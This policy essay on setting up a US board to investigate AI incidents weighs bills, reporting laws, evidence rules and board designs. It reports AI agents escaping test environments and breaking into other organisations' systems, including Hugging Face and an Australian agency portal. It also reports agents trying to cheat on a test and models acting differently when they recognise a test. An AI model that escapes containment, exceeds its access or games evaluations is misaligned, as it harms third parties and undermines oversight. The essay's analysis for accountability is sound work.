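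Congress has little time to pass either bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, after which the sponsors would have to reintroduce them. At a House hearing on 2 December, Democrats promised to investigate AI companies and set new rules for them in the new year, as Johnson (2026) reported in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*. The plans discussed there mostly concerned regulation. The SAFE AI Act, which three members outlined in November, would require companies to publish and follow safety frameworks and would penalise violations.

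### Arnold and Llerena's proposal

In a September 2026 Guardian article, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, proposed a federal investigative body. They argued that no government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate what happened at OpenAI. The new body would be able to compel documents and testimony, examine the AI systems involved and bring in outside experts such as METR. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes the article at length.

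They also proposed limits to protect developers. An investigation would open only on a clear trigger and cover only the incident in question. The law would protect certain confidential information, and a single agency would have priority over others to avoid duplication.

Most of this follows the NTSB, but limiting the inquiry to one incident could weaken the investigation if courts read the limit narrowly. A similar limit in OpenAI's agreement with METR left the wider pattern of breaches unexamined. A better limit would let investigators follow a suspected cause into earlier tests, or to another company that used the same contractor, but not search unrelated business records.

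According to LawAI (2026), Arnold also called in August for companies to be required to report incidents, and wanted both this requirement and the ability to investigate in place before the next major incident.

### What companies already have to report

Most recent laws on AI incidents concern reporting. California, New York and Illinois require developers of the most advanced models to report certain safety incidents to the state. These laws do not specify what investigation should follow or what evidence the developer must keep, as LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*.

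California's law, SB 53, sets a high threshold for incidents. Depending on its type, an incident must have caused death or injury, caused a catastrophe, or at least materially increased the risk of one. The law defines a catastrophe as killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face breach probably did not qualify, according to LawAI's *How Should AI Companies Approach Internal Use Reporting Under SB 53?*.

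If the incident had qualified, the law would have required OpenAI to report the date, the reason it qualified, a short plain description, and whether the company was using the model internally. Two sentences might have been enough: "Between 11 and 13 July, agents in an internal test gained unauthorised access to another company's computers. We consider that this materially increased catastrophic risk." A state official who read this would not know that agents had been reaching the internet since May, or that OpenAI had restarted its tests a few days before the attack. The reporting rule would also give the official no right to see the logs.

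The EU AI Act covers a different set of harms. It defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* argues that only the last of these could plausibly apply to the Hugging Face breach. Lawmakers wrote the definition for AI systems and did not adapt it when they added rules for the underlying models, so it is a poor fit for a model that escapes from a test without causing much damage. The reporting duty also does not begin until a company puts the model on the market.

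The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill from Representative Nathaniel Moran, would cover more. Developers would have to report dangerous activity to the Commerce Department within seven days of discovering it. For the most serious cases, the department would have to notify leaders in Congress within 48 hours. Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* lists attempts to evade human oversight among the reportable incidents. OpenAI's agents might have met that criterion weeks before they broke into another company. Developers could file a first report and add to it later, which suits incidents that nobody yet understands.

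A deadline that runs from discovery can still leave a long gap between an incident and its report. OpenAI's agents also broke into a statistics portal used by an Australian government agency in June, and the company learned of it in August, Johnson reports. Australia's prime minister said OpenAI did not tell him until 10 September, in an email to a general government inbox. A seven-day rule would have forced a report in August, but not in June, because OpenAI had not yet noticed the breach.

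The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require large developers to publish transparency reports and undergo independent audits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. It would also give the government an emergency power and override state law on three specific functions, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong. Auditors might find a badly sealed test environment before an agent escapes from it, but they mostly check whether a company follows its own procedures, while an accident investigator also asks whether the procedures were any good.

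A third federal bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require companies to report serious incidents and be able to suspend their most advanced models, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for violations, according to *OpenAI cyber incident fuels Capitol Hill action* from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Such penalties give companies a strong reason to report, but also lead their lawyers to control the wording of reports. Investigators would therefore need a separate way to talk to staff.

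### The evidence investigators would need

Investigators can collect the wreckage after a plane crash, but after an AI incident the company may change the model by continuing to train it, and its computers may delete the logs automatically. Investigators therefore need a rule that requires companies to keep specified evidence before anyone knows it will matter. Aircraft operators already have a duty to preserve wreckage and records, as Arnold and Llerena note.

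*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell et al., 2025) helps identify which records an AI company should keep by dividing the possible causes of an agent's behavior into three groups. System factors come from how developers built and trained the model. Contextual factors come from the situation, such as a web page with hidden instructions that redirect the agent. Cognitive factors are errors in the agent's own processing, such as misunderstanding a user's request. The paper argues that to tell these apart, investigators need logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system, access to the system, and information about the tools the agent used. Public databases of AI incidents rarely contain any of this.

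Under this scheme, METR had good evidence about contextual and cognitive factors at OpenAI but little about system factors, which its agreement with the company mostly excluded.

An investigator would also need records of what people did, including the alerts that monitoring software raised, the messages staff sent each other about them, and the approval for each test to start or resume. At the December hearing, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit, argued that incidents like the Hugging Face breach "trace back to human decisions" about test environments, credentials and goals. He was arguing for using existing law, but a safety investigator would want the same records.

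Companies would have to keep the model as well as the logs, because a developer may replace a test model within weeks and a later version may behave differently. The law could require the company to save an exact copy of any model involved in a reportable incident, along with the software and settings it ran with. Companies would also need to keep routine logs for longer than incidents usually take to discover. In the Australian case, a company that deleted its logs after 30 days might have had none left by the time it looked.

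### Running the incident again

Investigators with a saved model and test environment could repeat the event, which is impossible after a plane crash. They could then change one condition at a time, for example by removing the impossible tasks from the ExploitGym test, to see whether the agents still tried to cheat.

However, a model can behave differently each time it runs, so one harmless rerun proves little. If an agent breaks out in one of every 200 runs, investigators who repeat the test 50 times have about a 78 per cent chance of seeing no breakout, and might wrongly conclude that they had found and removed the cause. They would need about 600 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one.

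Hundreds of agents took part in the July attack, and many learned from each other's messages, so rerunning a single agent would miss part of the cause. Repeating the whole test would be expensive and would need better containment than the original had. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test, so LawAI suggests that companies report any such differences to California. Reruns are therefore most useful for checking an explanation investigators have reached from the logs.

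### A test agent's intrusion under each bill

An invented case shows how the bills might work. On 1 March a developer is testing an unreleased model when one of the agents gets out of the test environment. It finds a leaked password and copies patients' appointment records from a small company that makes booking software for dentists. The developer discovers this on 20 April.

Someone first has to tell the board about the intrusion. News accounts of the two bills mention no duty to tell it. Moran's bill would require a report to the Commerce Department by 27 April, but only if the department had already designated the model as dangerous enough. The department could find it difficult to designate a model that only its developer has seen. The board might otherwise hear of the intrusion from the software company or a journalist.

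The board then has to decide whether the case is within its remit. Johnson describes Markey's board as reviewing attacks by AI agents that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure. ExecutiveGov describes a wider remit that includes other systems, "particularly" those that support critical infrastructure. Health care is critical infrastructure in US policy, but a small supplier of booking software may not be, so the case could fall outside the remit Johnson describes but would probably fall within ExecutiveGov's version. Hugging Face would raise the same question, because many software developers depend on it but it is not obviously comparable to a power grid.

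Under the ROOT CAUSE Act, the members would vote on whether the incident met their published criteria for being important enough to investigate. They might reasonably decide that stolen dental appointments were not a major incident, even though the next agent to escape could reach a hospital. Publishing the criteria would at least make the reason for a refusal easier to challenge.

If Markey's board investigated, it could subpoena the logs, the test records and the staff who supervised the test. The developer might challenge the subpoenas in court, as Transocean did for years after the Macondo blowout. A board under the ROOT CAUSE Act might depend on the developer's cooperation, unless the bill's rules on access to information are stronger than the news accounts suggest. CISA might meanwhile be helping the software company recover, and the company could worry about what CISA would pass on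 to the board.

Both boards would end their investigations with recommendations. Markey's board would have to publish its findings, and could tell every developer how the agent got out. Neither bill is reported to set a deadline for the report or to require those who receive recommendations to respond. Without a duty to respond, the developer could ignore the advice and a competitor could repeat the mistake.

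Now suppose the agent reached the internet but stopped before it entered anyone's computers. Markey's board could examine this as a near miss, while the ROOT CAUSE board would probably not count it as a major incident. Markey's proposal would also create a voluntary, anonymised system for reporting near misses. Anonymity makes people more willing to report, but the board can't subpoena a company it can't identify. One solution is for a small office to know who filed each report and ask their permission before passing the case to investigators.

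### Deciding which events to investigate

A board that investigates only after serious harm will miss many of the events it could learn the most from. One alternative is to define an incident by what developers got wrong. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that a developer first make a case that its system does not threaten national security. Any event that weakens a claim in that case would count as an incident, which the developer would have to report to a government agency within 24 hours.

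This definition includes surprises, which are events that show experts misunderstood a system, even if no one was harmed. If OpenAI had claimed that agents in its tests could not reach the internet, the events of late May would have triggered a report about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. But the developer writes the claims, so a company could claim only that its containment was "appropriate", and then almost nothing would count as an incident. An agency would therefore have to approve the claims or require specific ones.

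A low reporting threshold would produce far more cases than a board could investigate. OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers are examining tens of thousands of incidents in which advanced models did things that outside evaluators would consider problematic, according to an Axios report cited in LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. The law should therefore set one threshold for reporting and a higher one for investigation. The NTSB has a similar division between aviation accidents and road crashes.

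An AI board could have a duty to investigate whenever an agent enters another organisation's systems without permission, so that members would not have to vote on whether to investigate the most politically awkward cases. The board could choose which near misses to look into. Congress could also let it order other companies to search their old tests for the same problem and report the results within two weeks.

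The scope of a reporting system also affects which incidents a board learns about. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reviews reporting in nine safety-critical industries to help design an American system. It covers harm that AI systems cause but excludes cases in which outsiders compromise an AI system. This exclusion is sensible for a research paper but harder for an agency to apply, because the agency may not know at first whether an AI agent broke its limits on its own or a criminal directed it.

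### Companies, secrets and staff

Investigators would need the developer's engineers to explain the logs and the training process. The board could adapt the NTSB's party system, with employees of the developer, the victim and perhaps the contractor that built the test environment working under its direction. The victim's staff would be especially useful because their records are separate from the developer's. The board should write the analysis without these participants, as the NTSB does, and decide for itself what to remove before publication, a decision OpenAI made for the METR report.

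Some secrecy would still be necessary because an agent's transcript may contain a working attack method, and details of training are valuable to competitors. But blacking out the sensitive words may not be enough. In May 2026 the NTSB took thousands of investigation dockets offline after it had published images of the sound on a cockpit recorder, according to Spokane Public Radio's *The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private* (2026). The law forbids releasing such recordings, but one man used AI tools to turn the images back into audio in about ten minutes. The NTSB soon restored most of the dockets, but 41 were still under review.

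An AI board would face people with similar tools and a stronger motive to recover what it redacted. It could publish its reasoning and a general account of the attack, and let a few outside researchers check the full evidence in a secure room. The public would learn less than it usually does from the NTSB, but more than it would from an investigation in which the company controls the redactions.

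The board's staff would need several kinds of expertise. Markey's bill mentions engineers, malware analysts and digital forensic specialists, who could trace how an agent got into a network. The board would also need people who understand how training produces an agent's behavior, and others who can investigate management. Without management investigators, it might repeat the pattern Cedergren and Petersen found in railway reports, where technical investigators mostly found technical causes.

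The BRIDGE AI Act, a companion to the ROOT CAUSE Act, would start a pilot program at CISA to recruit AI specialists from companies, universities and national laboratories. Such a program could also supply an investigation board with specialists for a year or two at a time. They would know current technology, but they would need to stay out of cases involving former employers or companies they hoped to join.

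### Objections to a new board

The events of 2026 suggest that a permanent AI board would have enough serious cases to keep it busy. According to LawAI, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models entered real systems without permission, Google said its Gemini model had hacked three companies during tests in May, and OpenAI's agents broke into several organisations. But these cases came from one type of test within a few months, and companies may now prevent most cases like them. If the number of incidents fell, a small permanent staff would be less wasteful than a large one.

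The variety of incidents is a more serious problem. A fake video of a politician and an agent that breaks into a computer are both AI incidents, but the same person is unlikely to be good at investigating both. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a project that uses language models to sort entries in a public database by risk and severity. This helps people notice trends but doesn't explain what caused any single event. House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* describes a bill that would support common definitions and a national database, which would make reports easier to compare.

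Markey, Luttrell and Torres mostly avoid the problem by limiting their boards to cybersecurity. This gives the investigators a manageable field, but it probably excludes cases where an AI system gives many patients dangerous medical advice or helps someone make a biological weapon. Congress could add other kinds of incident once the board had staff who understood them.

Representative Eric Burlison, a Republican, said at the December hearing that a regulation could take two or three years to develop, by which time the technology "will probably look entirely different". A board that took as long as the Chemical Safety Board did over Macondo would have the same problem. But a board can make safety recommendations without the long process of writing a rule. METR's report and the NTSB's urgent recommendations on the Potomac collision each came out about six weeks after the event. An AI board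 could publish urgent advice first and finish its analysis of management later. Findings about management also last longer, because even after companies replace their current models, they will still have to decide who can stop a test.

Most of the expertise is in the companies, but METR and Redwood explained the agents' motives better than OpenAI did. They depended on OpenAI to share evidence voluntarily. A board could hire similar specialists and give them a legal right to the evidence, although companies might then be less willing to work with METR on other projects.

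Companies could also come to dominate the board. Few people have the expertise its members would need, and many of those who do would have worked for a large AI company or would expect to. Conflict-of-interest rules can keep someone out of a particular case, but they do little about assumptions shared across the industry. Congress could reserve some seats for people who have investigated accidents in other industries, and require an outside review every five years, as the Dutch parliament did for its safety board.

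Other critics say existing laws and agencies are enough. Burlison pointed to laws against fraud, theft and computer crime, and Chilson wants the Federal Trade Commission to be more aggressive. But enforcers investigate whether a company broke the law, and if it did not, the cause of the incident may remain unexplained. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, for example, requires intent to gain unauthorised access, and Johnson notes that in many of the reported cases no person asked the agent to break in.

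Senator Josh Hawley has suggested changing that law so that developers are criminally liable for hacks by their agents. This could make companies more careful, but it would also make almost every such intrusion a possible crime. The NTSB loses its priority in an investigation when the attorney general concludes that an event may have been a crime. If Congress copied that rule for an AI board, the FBI could routinely take priority over the safety investigators. Employees would also have good reason to stay silent. Lawmakers who want both the board and criminal liability would need to keep what employees tell the board out of criminal trials, while still letting prosecutors collect their own evidence.

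### A new board, an added unit or a commission in waiting

An independent agency would be best placed to criticise both the companies and the government. But it would be slow to start, and a hostile president or Congress could easily weaken a small agency. An AI board that took eight years to open, as the Chemical Safety Board did, would miss the period its sponsors are most worried about.

A unit inside an existing agency could start sooner because it would already have offices, lawyers and security clearances. A bill from the Office of Senator Warner (2026) would have the commerce secretary set up an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board inside an existing institute within 90 days, with some members chosen by the heads of CISA and the government's standards institute. The board would address AI risks in general, so it would not replace an accident investigator, but the deadline shows how quickly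 lawmakers think a board inside an existing agency could start.

The choice of agency matters more than the speed. CISA knows how to respond to intrusions but needs companies to trust it during emergencies. Incident reports may end up going to the Commerce Department. The NTSB already works in the right way and has the most experience dealing with witnesses and companies, but it has been losing staff and would need an almost entirely new technical group. Wherever Congress put the unit, its head would need a fixed term, a separate budget and the right to publish without the agency's approval.

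A commission arranged in advance, like the one NASA activated after the loss of Columbia, would cost little between incidents. Congress could choose the seats, write the charter and grant subpoena power now, and have the commission start automatically after a defined event. It could recruit leading specialists who would never join a government agency permanently. But because several companies disclosed intrusions within a few months, such a commission would have started repeatedly in 2026. It would also have had no staff between cases to search for a common cause or check whether companies had followed its advice.

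These forms can be combined. A small permanent unit could receive reports, preserve evidence and handle ordinary intrusions. For a disaster, it could call on a reserve of outside specialists. The unit could begin inside an existing agency, as the NTSB did, if the law set a date for making it independent.
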